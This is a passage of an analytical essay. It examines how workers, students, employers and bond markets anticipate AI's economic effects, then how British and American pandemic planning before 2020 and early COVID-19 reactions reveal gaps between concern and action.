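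They found no statistically significant effect. In occupations where the exposure score predicted AI use ten percentage points higher, job advertisements fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations, but the margin of uncertainty easily included zero. The monthly chance of going from work to unemployment, normally around 1.1%, rose by 0.14 points, which was also not statistically significant. The data rule out a relative fall in advertisements of more than about 8% and a rise in that monthly chance of more than about 0.37 points. These limits exclude a collapse, but a rise of 0.37 points would increase the monthly chance by a third, so a fairly serious increase in layoffs could have gone undetected.

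Job advertisements did fall in one version of the test, which used an exposure score that Anthropic had built largely from how people actually use Claude. They fell by 11% for the same difference in predicted use, a highly significant result. Hartley and colleagues distrust it because struggling firms may adopt AI to save money, in which case the firms' troubles would cause the AI use. That worry is reasonable, but their conclusion that the findings survive a change of exposure measure is true of layoffs and not of job advertisements.

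The dates of the data matter more than the choice of score. The advertisement data end in February 2025, just before METR put the time horizon of a leading model at about 50 minutes, and the layoff data end in November 2025. Workers who answered in March 2026 were predicting events up to March 2028, so the abstract's claim that their fears "are not borne out" is premature. The paper's conclusion is more careful and leaves open whether workers are foreseeing real losses or misreading their experience.

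AI may already be reducing employment among young workers. Between 2022 and 2025, employment among early-career workers in exposed occupations such as software development fell by 16% in relative terms, while employment among more experienced workers held steady, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors*. This is compatible with finding no effect overall, because if early-career workers make up a tenth of an occupation, a 16% fall among them reduces its total employment by only 1.6%. Employers can also shrink a junior workforce without layoffs by not replacing people who leave.

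### Why other people's jobs seem less safe

People usually expect AI to hit others harder than themselves. Blue Rose Research asked Americans about several threats in March 2026:

| Possible effect of AI | Concerned |
|---|---|
| Young people entering the workforce find fewer openings | 79% |
| Entire industries disappear faster than new ones appear | 77% |
| Wages fall "for people like you" | 72% |
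| You or someone in your family loses a job in the next year | 56% |

The questions differ in more than whose job is at stake, so the gap between 79% and 56% is not necessarily wishful thinking. Only the last question has a deadline, and fewer openings for young people are much more likely than a layoff in one particular household. If AI were going to take one job in 20 next year, everyone could sensibly worry about workers in general, and 95% of workers would be right to expect to keep their own jobs.

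The wage question helps separate these explanations because it concerns people like the respondent but sets no date. Concern is seven points lower for "people like you" than for young people, and another 16 points lower for a job loss within a year. The questions also cover different harms, so the comparison is rough, but the deadline and the severity of the event seem to matter more than whether it happens to the respondent.

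A better test for bias is to ask people how likely the same event is for themselves and for others. Anthropic asked its users how likely they, a peer, a junior colleague and a senior colleague each were to lose, within a year, a job they wanted to keep. Ten per cent thought it likely or very likely for themselves, and respondents on average worried more about others. In a representative group of workers, this would suggest bias, because they cannot all be safer than their colleagues. But frequent Claude users may be safer than most, and people know things about their own position, such as a manager's promise, that they do not know about anybody else's.

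They worried most about juniors, and the employment figures suggest that this was the right group to worry about. But they probably exaggerated the danger. Over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job within a year above 60%, which is far worse than a 16% relative decline over three years. By contrast, the German workers in the earlier experiment underestimated how automatable their own occupations were, which looks much more like bias than anything in the Blue Rose figures.

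Concern about one's own job also depends heavily on how the pollster asks. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) reports that roughly a fifth of US workers were at least somewhat concerned that AI might replace their job within five years. This is far below the 56% who worried about their family within one year, even though the period is four years longer. A family usually includes several people to worry about, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

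### Degrees and careers

Students have changed direction more visibly than workers. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* (2026) reports a survey of 3,801 American students in October 2025, in which 16% said they had already changed their field of study because of AI's potential impact, including 21% of men and 12% of women. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports that 47% of students, and 70% of those studying technology, had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing.

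The students came from a volunteer online panel and gave their own reasons for their decisions. A student who left engineering because she was failing calculus may prefer to say she left because of AI. Enrolment records are more reliable about what students did, but not about why they did it.

Enrolment records show a clear turn away from computer science. In autumn 2025, enrolment in computer and information sciences fell at every level of study and every type of institution, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that collects records from American colleges. The declines ranged from 3.6% at colleges that mainly award two-year degrees to 14% among graduate students, while enrolment across all subjects grew by 1%. At the University of Tennessee, the number of computer science undergraduates rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 the next year (MarketWatch,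 2026). Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in its final year and 34 in the year below.

The student with a place to study computer science in 2026 would therefore have been one of many if she had turned it down. But those who left may have been reacting to a fall in hiring that had already happened. Enrolment at Tennessee was still rising in 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared. By the time it fell, companies had slowed their hiring of entry-level developers, according to ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026). A student can read about jobless graduates and pick another subject without having any view about AI in 2030. Graduate enrolment is even harder to interpret, since many computer science graduate students come from abroad and visa rules affect them.

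Some students have moved only to closely related subjects. The National Student Clearinghouse counted nearly 80,000 students of data science and data analytics by autumn 2025, and both subjects were growing fast. Choosing these degrees makes more sense as a bet that employers will want people who work with AI, or as a preference for the newer and more fashionable name, than as a way to avoid competing with AI, which can also write software and analyse data.

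Total college enrolment rose by only 0.2% in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), so the prospect of machines soon doing graduates' work has not led young people to give up on college. Community colleges, where many adults go to retrain, were the only sector to grow. AI may have contributed, but The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also points to affordability and new limits on federal loans for graduate students.

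Gallup's survey gives a better idea of how often AI is a reason to study at all, because its sample included students up to age 59. About one in seven called preparing for AI and other new technology an important reason for enrolling, and 12% cited concern about AI's effect on the job market. Traditional motives, such as higher pay, remained far more common. These figures exclude people who considered retraining but decided against it.

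Most workers learn to use AI on the job, and how much they learn depends a good deal on their employer. In a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 employees, Makridis found that the share using AI at least several times a week rose from under 10% in 2023 to over 27% in early 2026. People who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent users. Practising with a chatbot that the company pays for is useful, but it barely counts as preparation because the worker gives up little and can stop at any time.

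Saving more would count as a response to AI. Earlier research cited by Hartley and colleagues found that workers who expect to lose their jobs cut their spending before they lose them. If fear of AI has the same effect, the workers who answered 36% should already be spending less than similar workers who answered 2%. Hartley's team did not ask about this, but linking the workers' answers to their bank records would be one way to find out.

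### Employers expected more than they did

Managers seem to have overestimated how quickly AI would cut jobs, which is the opposite mistake from planning late. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount over the following year. In the 2026 survey, 14% said it had done so and two-thirds reported little or no change, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026). Even so, 39% of the 2026 respondents expected cuts in the year ahead.

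If the 2026 respondents overestimate cuts by as much as the 2025 respondents did, about 17% will report cuts next summer. This projection is crude, partly because the two surveys may not have reached the same companies. It also counts a firm that let two clerks go the same as one that closed a department.

A missed forecast may just have been too early. An executive who sees AI write a report in 30 seconds can imagine a smaller department, but still has to rearrange the work, check the output and decide who is responsible for errors. Some firms have probably also stopped recruiting instead of cutting staff, and if their other departments were growing, total headcount would hardly change. A drop in recruiting would fit the fall in employment among young workers.

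Layoff announcements are not much better evidence than forecasts. Hartley and colleagues list Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and other large companies that have cited AI as a reason for layoffs since 2025. But executives have an incentive to cite AI, because saying that it has made staff unnecessary sounds more impressive than saying that the company hired too many people in 2021.

### What interest rates should reveal

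Investors have the strongest incentive to be right about timing, since they lose money if they are late. But share prices don't clearly show what investors expect. Very fast growth might raise prices, while human extinction would make shares worthless, so investors who thought both were possible could leave prices unchanged. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, therefore looked at real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation.

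Their argument is that either outcome makes saving less attractive. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has less reason to save today, and so does someone who expects to be dead. If many people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract money. A standard formula in economics, with a term added for extinction, puts it like this:

r = ρ + δ + γg

The real interest rate is r, ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1%, growth at 2%, no chance of extinction and γ at 1, the real interest rate is 3%. If growth rises to 30%, roughly what the three economists mean by transformative AI, the rate rises to 31%. If growth stays at 2% but there is a 10% yearly chance of extinction, the rate rises to 13%.

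Actual rates are nowhere near that. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded in March, Halperin noted that the 30-year real rate was 2.75%. This was the highest for at least 20 years but within the historical range. In their original post, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely for decades or markets are badly wrong about it.

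The formula assumes that investors are certain about the future, and allowing for doubt makes low rates less informative. Suppose an investor thinks there is a probability p that a bond's repayment will be worthless to her, because by then she will be dead or too rich to notice it. She will pay only 1 − p times as much for the bond, which raises the yearly rate on a T-year bond by about −ln(1 − p)/T.

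| Chance that the repayment will be worthless | Rise in the 10-year rate | Rise in the 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

The 10-year real rate on US government bonds was 2.92% on November 16, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). If the rate would have been 1.5% without AI, this simple model allows for a chance of about 13% that AI will end the world or end scarcity by late 2036. Even if the whole 2.92% were due to AI, the chance would be only 25%. So bond investors do not appear to have dismissed drastic change, but they do not appear to share the views of Anthropic's staff either, whose answers implied growth of about 17% in 2030. If investors expected that growth to start in 2030 and last, the formula would put the 10-year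 rate at around 12%.

### Reasons to distrust the signal

The formula also leaves out precautionary saving. People who are unsure whether AI will make them rich or unemployed may save more in case they lose their jobs, which pushes interest rates down. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) presents a model in which long-run growth averages about 7% a year but varies enormously between scenarios, and the risk-free interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. If the model is right, investors could expect growth three times as fast as normal, and this would not be obvious from government bond yields.

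Whether people have reason to save also depends on what the growth consists of. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". A person who could afford ten times as many sandwiches would have little use for more money. But if AI produced a treatment that added 30 healthy years to her life, she might want money in 2040 more than she does now, and would have good reason to save for the treatment.

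People may also save because they expect AI to reward those who already own things. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete for a share of the future economy by building up wealth beforehand, and that accept a lower return on productive capital to do so. Interest rates in the model still rise well before the technology arrives, which supports the original argument, but the model also shows that the different returns investors earn need not move together.

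Halperin thinks interest rates are evidence against 30% economic growth arriving soon, but that a rise to 5% would be hard to detect in them. An increase in growth from 2% to 5% would still be extraordinary, and enough to upset a student's career plans.

### How bonds react to new models

The level of interest rates reflects wars, deficits and central banks as well as AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tried to isolate the effect of AI by looking at what happened to US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. In the simple theory, long-term rates should rise if a release makes investors expect transformative AI sooner.

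Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, and measured how often yields moved as much around those dates. After they corrected for testing many kinds of bond at once, the result was significant in a window of 15 trading days either side of a release (p = 0.039), but not with 30 days either side (p = 0.132).

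The falls were concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Bonds moved little around the 13 releases after which forecasters expected it later. This pattern makes the result harder to dismiss as chance, but the result is still hard to explain because bonds moved in the wrong direction in response to faster progress.

If the simple theory still holds, the average model release made investors expect either consumption growth to be about 0.05 percentage points a year lower or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome to be about 0.1 points lower. Investors might have been reassured that each new model was ordinary. But Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron offer another explanation in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Faster growth raises tax revenue far more than government spending, so the government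 is more likely to repay its debts comfortably. By their estimate, an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt. Investors who became more optimistic about AI would then accept lower interest rates on that debt.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by Daniel Björkegren, complicates both explanations. Björkegren found that rates fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. It is not clear why investors would expect a different future for the whole economy when a model is downloadable.

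If each of 30 releases had permanently lowered long-term rates by 0.1 percentage points, together they would have lowered them by three points, yet rates were higher at the end of 2025 than in November 2022. Either the effect wears off or other forces outweighed it. Andrews and Farboodi have good evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but the direction of the movement does not show whether investors expect more growth, less growth or better tax receipts.

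### The spending boom of 2026

While bond investors hesitated, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle increased their investment from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. As of June, their forecasts for 2026 totaled about $755 billion, according to Wachter and Wachter's calculations from company disclosures. The 2026 figure is about 2.4% of US economic output, compared with about 1.5% for telecommunications investment at the peak of the late-1990s boom. The companies risk bankruptcy if their profits do not grow to match their investment.

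Wachter and Wachter estimate how much growth would justify this spending. Productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 2.7-fold. If progress then stopped, the US economy would be about 5% larger by 2030 than it would otherwise have been, and with further leaps it could be up to 58% larger. These figures assume that the companies have judged their investments correctly, an assumption that investors in the telecommunications boom also made, wrongly.

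The AI boom has probably raised interest rates through company borrowing, a more direct route than beliefs about the future. When large borrowers compete for savings, rates rise even if savers expect little from AI. Robertson (2026) reports in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, more than double the total for all of 2025. The 30-year real rate had reached about 3%, close to an 18-year high.

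The US government, however, borrows more than AI companies do, and was on course for a deficit of $1.9 trillion. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames this deficit for high interest rates, and argues that rates should have fallen in early November, when investors dumped AI shares after the midterm elections. Long-term rates hardly moved, but this evidence covers only one week, and a surprisingly strong jobs report that Friday would have pushed rates up anyway. In a sell-off the month before, bond yields tumbled as investors fled AI shares, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026). That drop is not conclusive either, because frightened investors buy government bonds whatever has frightened them.

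The spending and the interest rates are compatible if investors expect AI to be very profitable but not to transform the economy within a decade. In this outcome, which Halperin compares to the dot-com boom, AI companies grow fast and the economy has a burst of growth that stays far below 30%. A data centre can repay its cost if the AI it runs takes over a modest share of the world's office work, so its owners can borrow to build it without expecting AI to transform their own lives before they repay the bonds.

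## Inquiries into pandemic planning before 2020

Government records of pandemic planning, unlike enrolment figures or bond yields, often include the reasons for a delay. In the years before COVID-19, the British and American governments each rehearsed a pandemic and listed the gaps in their preparations. In January 2020, both still had most of those gaps to fill.

Much of the British evidence comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which can compel people to hand over documents and testify under oath. Its chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, reported on preparedness in July 2024. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded that the UK had been "ill prepared" for a catastrophic emergency of any kind, although many people at home and abroad had thought it among the best-prepared countries in the world.

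### Two rehearsals

Public Health England ran Exercise Cygnus to test Britain's response to a severe influenza pandemic, and published the official account as *Annex B* (2020). The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran the American equivalent, Crimson Contagion, and described it in the *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020).

| | Exercise Cygnus | Crimson Contagion |
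|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 18–20, 2016 | August 13–16, 2019 |
| Imagined disease | Influenza affecting up to half of the UK population | H7N9 bird flu from China, with 110 million Americans ill |
| Deaths expected | 200,000–400,000 | 586,000 |
| Starting point | Week seven of the UK's response | 47 days after the first US case |
| Who took part | More than 950 people from 13 government departments, the devolved governments, the health service, eight local planning groups and six prisons | 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 74 local health bodies, 87 hospitals and over 100 private health organisations |

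Both exercises began about seven weeks in, so neither gave officials any practice at catching the first cases.

In Cygnus, people worked from their usual desks, phoned and emailed one another, and held four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. Public Health England concluded that the country's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". This finding alone would not be very alarming because, according to the UK Government's *Annex A* (2020), the exercise was meant to test systems "to the extreme".

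The details were more worrying because they would also matter in a milder pandemic. The national strategy, written in 2011, referred to organisations that no longer existed. Some procedures existed only in the memories of staff who had dealt with swine flu in 2009. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that social care could cope.

Cygnus did lead to at least one change. During the exercise, officials asked the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, arguing that this would save more lives overall. He refused. The request exposed the problem more clearly than any document had, and officials later wrote new rules for making such decisions.

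### What became of the 22 lessons

Public Health England drew 22 detailed lessons from Cygnus, and ministers discussed the exercise in February 2017. The prime minister, Theresa May, called pandemic influenza the greatest risk the country faced. The ministers agreed that officials should look at keeping non-essential workers at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and consider more radical ways to slow transmission. Two months later, a new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board drew up a work plan that included none of the three.

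The work it did include soon fell behind. By August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit, was warning of a lack of resources. The ministers' committee never met again, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him. He had taken other people's apparent calm as evidence that there was no emergency, as the students in the smoke-filled room did.

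By January 2020, officials had drafted an emergency bill and done some of the work on managing large numbers of deaths. They had not finished planning for extra capacity in hospitals and social care, and had not revised the 2011 strategy. An internal progress table from June 2020 listed 14 of the 22 lessons as incomplete. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020) records a minister telling Parliament four months later that the government had accepted all 22 recommendations and "acted on each". Both accounts could be accurate if "acted on" includes work that had started but was not finished.

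In September 2018, officials followed up Cygnus with Exercise Pica, which covered family doctors and other primary care, an area Cygnus had left out (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023). They were better at holding further exercises than at acting on the lessons of earlier ones, and Hallett thought that exercises and reports had become ends in themselves.

Exercise Alice, an earlier exercise held in February 2016, was closer to what happened in 2020. It simulated an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease, that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases. Participants discussed South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during a real MERS outbreak the year before. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea's methods and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and it completed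 neither of those two. The Local Government Association, whose members would have had to help with any quarantine, did not learn of the exercise until autumn 2022.

### Crimson Contagion's gaps

Participants in the American exercise could not agree on who was in charge. Government plans made HHS the lead agency, but it had no power to assign tasks to other departments and no money to pay them. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had that power and money for hurricanes, but nobody was sure whether the law let it use them for influenza. States did not know where to send requests for ventilators and masks. When they got no acknowledgement, they sent the requests again, which added to the confusion.

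HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and supplies, but an emergency request to Congress could take two months or more. The United States could not make enough vaccines, masks or syringes for itself, and HHS expected foreign suppliers to run short too.

HuffPost, citing The New York Times, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of these lessons, but it had very little time to act. HHS circulated a draft report, marked for official use only, in October 2019 and dated the final version January 2020. The final version still recommended a $10 billion contingency fund, clearer rules on who leads, and more domestic manufacturing. The president had ordered HHS in September 2019 to estimate the cost of expanding vaccine production, but no government could have built the factories by the new year.

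A fairer criticism is that the gaps were already known. HHS had set up the exercise because of difficulties during the swine flu, Ebola and Zika outbreaks, and wrote that the exercise had "confirmed" the main weaknesses. An official who read the draft in October 2019 would have learned little new about the individual problems, though perhaps more about how badly they made each other worse.

### A public warning and a flattering ranking

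The governments kept these findings largely to themselves, but the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board published a similar warning in September 2019. *A World at Risk* (2019) describes the Board as an independent panel that the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) set up in 2018. The Board wrote that "the world is not prepared." In a passage quoted in The Independent's *World facing ‘acute risk of devastating disease pandemics’ which would kill millions*, it warned of a fast-moving respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy.

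The Board did not predict when a pandemic would start, although COVID-19 appeared about three months after its warning. The same warning would have been just as right in 2012, and a finance minister who read it could not tell whether the money was needed that year or in 20 years. The Board's review of what panels had recommended after swine flu and the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic was more useful evidence. It found that governments had carried out many of the recommendations poorly or not at all, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Report highlights threat of a respiratory pathogen killing 50 to 80 million* (2019).

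A month later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, working with the Economist Intelligence Unit, published the Global Health Security Index, which scored the preparedness of 195 countries out of 100. Its results were more reassuring for the United States, which ranked first with 83.5, and the United Kingdom, which ranked second with 77.9. The average score was about 40, and the index's developers stressed that no country was fully prepared.

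Analysts compiled the scores by using public sources to answer 140 questions about prevention, detection, response, health systems, compliance with international norms, and wider political and economic risks. Many of the questions asked whether a country had a particular law, plan, laboratory or exercise. A government could therefore gain credit for having a pandemic plan even if the plan was out of date, and analysts could not learn from public sources that Britain had stopped work on improving its own. In 2019 they had no access to the Cygnus report, which the British government did not publish until 2020.

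The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the Inquiry that the index proved "a very poor indicator of outcomes in the face of an actual pandemic". Early comparisons supported him, since high-scoring countries tended to report more COVID-19 deaths. But these countries also have older populations and count deaths more completely. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had helped to build the index, adjusted for both factors and found that higher scores were associated with fewer excess deaths. The United States remained a clear exception. The index probably measured something useful about countries in general, such as whether they had working laboratories, but it was a poor guide to how the two top-ranked countries would do.

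### The wrong disease

Hallett's best-known finding is that Britain prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners reasonably put influenza first, since it had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, but they mistakenly assumed that a plan for influenza would work for every other disease. Britain's arrangements for coronaviruses were very small. England had four specialist centres for dangerous airborne diseases, with eight beds in total, and Public Health England planned for a few hundred cases at most.

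Officials had therefore planned for a huge outbreak of influenza and for a small outbreak of something worse. Nobody in the health department or Public Health England considered Cygnus and Alice together and asked what to do about a new disease that spread as widely as influenza. The influenza plans focused on coping with the sick and the dead. In South Korea and Taiwan, which had recent experience of MERS and SARS, officials believed they could stop a virus by testing, tracing contacts and isolating people, and had built the laboratories this required.

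Britain had less experience to learn from. It had only one confirmed case of SARS in 2003, and swine flu turned out to be mild. Hallett thinks swine flu lulled the authorities into a false sense of security. It may also have made officials distrust warnings, since in 2009 they bought vaccines and protective equipment for a disaster that never came. The Cumbrian farmers, by contrast, had learned to distrust reassurances after hearing some that proved wrong.

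### Divided responsibility and borrowed staff

Hallett describes the bodies responsible for emergency planning as "labyrinthine". For example, the UK government controls the border, but England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland are each responsible for health measures there. A 2017 review found that at least five kinds of organisation had health duties at ports and that no document explained how they should work together. In November 2019, officials agreed on a programme to fix this. The Welsh pandemic board appears to have put off its own work until the UK board had revised the 2011 strategy, but the UK board never revised it.

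The same small group of people also had to plan for other emergencies. From late 2018 the government moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. In January 2019 Hammond's unit paused all but a few essential activities. Northern Ireland stopped its work on hospital capacity in a pandemic and did not restart it before COVID-19. Scotland's pandemic board did not meet between November 2018 and June 2019.

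These decisions show the difference between concern and salience more clearly than any poll. Officials put influenza at the top of the national risk register, but there they were rating hazards placed in front of them, much as Slovic's subjects did. Staff time was scarcer, and it went to Brexit. That was not necessarily foolish, because a departure without a deal had a date, March 29, 2019, and ministers could expect blame within days if medicines ran short. A pandemic might come in any year, so postponing the work by a month always seemed to carry little risk, and officials could postpone it again the next month.

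Yellowhammer cannot explain all of the delay, because the board's work was already late. The government had reassigned staff for at least 32 emergencies since 2009, so if Brexit had not interrupted the work, something else might well have. Ebola had already delayed Cygnus, which officials started planning in 2014. Yellowhammer may even have helped Britain prepare for a pandemic. Oliver Dowden, a minister at the time, told the Inquiry that it made Britain "match fit" by adding about 15,000 staff whom the government could redeploy, and other witnesses mentioned larger medicine stocks and better knowledge of supply chains.

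### Experts who shared the error

Before 2020, some scientists came close to warning of a coronavirus pandemic. Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at England's public health laboratories, wrote in 2003 that another SARS outbreak might be hard to control and that the country needed more laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds. By 2018 the WHO's list of research priorities included SARS, MERS and "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown disease.

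But the government's advisers mostly worked within the influenza plan. Peter Horby, who chaired its committee on new respiratory viruses, said that the health department largely set the agenda and did not encourage members to go beyond it. Wendy Barclay, another member, said she had assumed, without knowing, that other groups were discussing the wider questions. This resembles diffusion of responsibility, although these specialists met regularly and could have asked. Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer until 2019, regretted the reliance on influenza planning, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

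At least ten witnesses blamed *groupthink*, in which members of a group come to think about the same things in the same way. Two rejected the idea. Hallett accepts it in part but notes that the word describes an outcome without explaining it. Groupthink is also a convenient explanation for witnesses because it spreads the blame over everyone.

The instructions to advisers are a more specific explanation, and witnesses disagreed about how to change them. Jonathan Van-Tam, a former deputy chief medical officer, thought that committees should answer the government's questions and that the government should ask better ones. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, suggested that committees spend about 20% of their time on matters nobody has asked about. But he said he would have been surprised if a scientific committee had raised mass quarantine between emergencies without a senior politician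 asking about it. Ministers would not have thought to ask, and scientists did not think they should be the ones to suggest it. Hallett agreed with Whitty's 20% suggestion and also recommended *red teams*, groups of outsiders who challenge a plan.

The error weakens the idea that preparation mainly means getting expert knowledge to everyone else, because better communication would have passed on the advisers' assumptions about influenza along with their knowledge.

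### Hindsight

The Inquiry gathered more than 200 witness statements, disclosed over 18,000 documents to the parties and questioned 68 witnesses about preparedness. This is strong evidence of what officials knew and when. For example, three tasks agreed in the February 2017 minutes are missing from the April work plan. Testimony about motives is weaker, because witnesses were defending their reputations. Hancock said that Public Health England had refused to use private laboratories, while its former chief executive said that mass testing had never been its job.

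An inquiry cannot show how unusual the failures were, because Hallett investigated the plan that the country turned out to need. Officials may have left just as many recommendations unfinished after exercises on floods, power cuts or terrorist attacks, but nobody holds a public inquiry into a disaster that did not happen. Without knowing the usual rate, it is hard to say whether leaving 14 of 22 lessons unfinished is scandalous or normal for a government department. It is also impossible to observe how Britain would have fared if it had finished all 22. South Korea and Taiwan are the closest comparisons, but they differed from Britain in much more than their plans.

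Hallett writes that the cost of failing to prepare vastly outweighs the cost of preparing. A treasury deciding in advance has to multiply the benefit of preparing by the chance of a pandemic. Suppose a pandemic would cost Britain £300 billion, better preparation would cut that by a tenth, and the chance of one is 2% a year. Preparation would then be worth up to £600 million a year. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that her conclusion does not depend on knowing that a pandemic was about to start.

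Britain actually spent far less on one kind of preparation. Between 2009 and January 2020 it committed about £3.8 million to "hibernated" studies, which scientists design in advance and start when an outbreak begins. That is roughly £380,000 a year, from a health research budget of more than £1 billion. Such studies are cheap while dormant, and the figure excludes other pandemic research, but the budget left plenty of room for an increase.

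### Panic and neglect

Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former WHO head who co-chaired the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, described the usual approach to health emergencies as "a cycle of panic and neglect" in the National Academy of Medicine's *World at Risk from Deadly Pandemics*. Governments spend heavily when an outbreak frightens them and lose interest when it ends.

The cycle is visible in the grants that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gives state and local health departments to prepare for emergencies. Congress provided about $940 million in 2002, just after the anthrax letters of 2001. By 2019 the sum had fallen to $675 million, about half as much after inflation. Emergency spending during the COVID-19 pandemic was enormous, but this routine funding rose only to $735 million by 2023, which was worth less than the 2019 sum after inflation.

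Funding for Ebola followed the same pattern on a larger scale. Congress approved about $5.4 billion in December 2014, much of it available only for a limited period. As the money ran out in early 2018, the CDC planned to scale back epidemic prevention in 39 of the 49 countries where it did this work, though Congress later replaced some of the funds. The White House asked for $1.9 billion to fight Zika in February 2016, and Congress approved $1.1 billion in late September, after most of the mosquito season. HHS has a standing Public Health Emergency Fund to avoid such delays, but Congress has rarely put money in it, and in 2016 it held about $57,000.

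A few quiet years provide very little evidence about the risk of rare events, so they are a weak reason to cut budgets. Suppose an official thinks the yearly chance of a pandemic is equally likely to be 2% or 4%, for an average of 3%. After five years without one, her estimate should fall only to about 2.95%. The number of people who remember the last outbreak falls much faster, and voters rarely reward a minister for a disaster that did not happen.

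### Preparedness in 2026

Britain has acted on some of the Inquiry's findings. In autumn 2025 it ran Exercise Pegasus, its first national pandemic exercise on that scale since Cygnus nine years earlier. Hallett had recommended one at least every three years. The UK Government (2025) marked her recommendation on regular reports to parliaments as closed that June, while work on data, exercises and publishing their lessons continued. Hallett had also criticised the government's 2023 strategy on biological threats for setting no deadlines by which to judge it. In its response to a later Inquiry report, the government promised to track its commitments on a dashboard, which would make a quiet year like the readiness board's easier to notice if people check it.

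International preparation has stalled at a late stage. In May 2025, after three years of negotiation, the WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty meant to prevent another scramble for vaccines. Under its central bargain, countries quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers who use them give the WHO access to vaccines, drugs and tests. In a pandemic, participating companies would aim to provide 20% of their production as it is made, at least half of it free.

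The negotiators left the details of this exchange to an annex. They were due to present it to the World Health Assembly in May 2026, but it is still unfinished. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 countries then ratify it. The United States, which ranked first in the 2019 index, left the WHO in January 2026.

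## Polls, movement data and markets in the first months of COVID-19

People who warned of a pandemic before 2020 could not say when it would start. On January 30, 2020, the WHO could name a virus and list the countries it had reached, and it declared a "public health emergency of international concern", the highest alert its rules then allowed. China then had more than 7,700 confirmed cases and 170 deaths, and 18 other countries had a total of 82 cases, according to *WHO declares Public Health Emergency on novel coronavirus* (2020), a statement from PAHO, the WHO's office for the Americas.

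Most people in Europe and North America carried on as usual for about six more weeks, then changed how they lived within days. Pollsters, phone companies and stock exchanges were collecting data throughout, so we can compare what specialists said with what everyone else did.

| 2020 | Experts and officials | Public and investors |
|---|---|---|
| January 30 | The WHO declares an international emergency | US share prices close slightly higher |
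| February 3–16 | Taiwan starts rationing masks | 61% of Americans say the economy is getting better |
| February 19 | | US share prices reach a record |
| February 25 | A senior US health official warns of severe disruption to daily life | US share prices fall by about 3% for the second day running |
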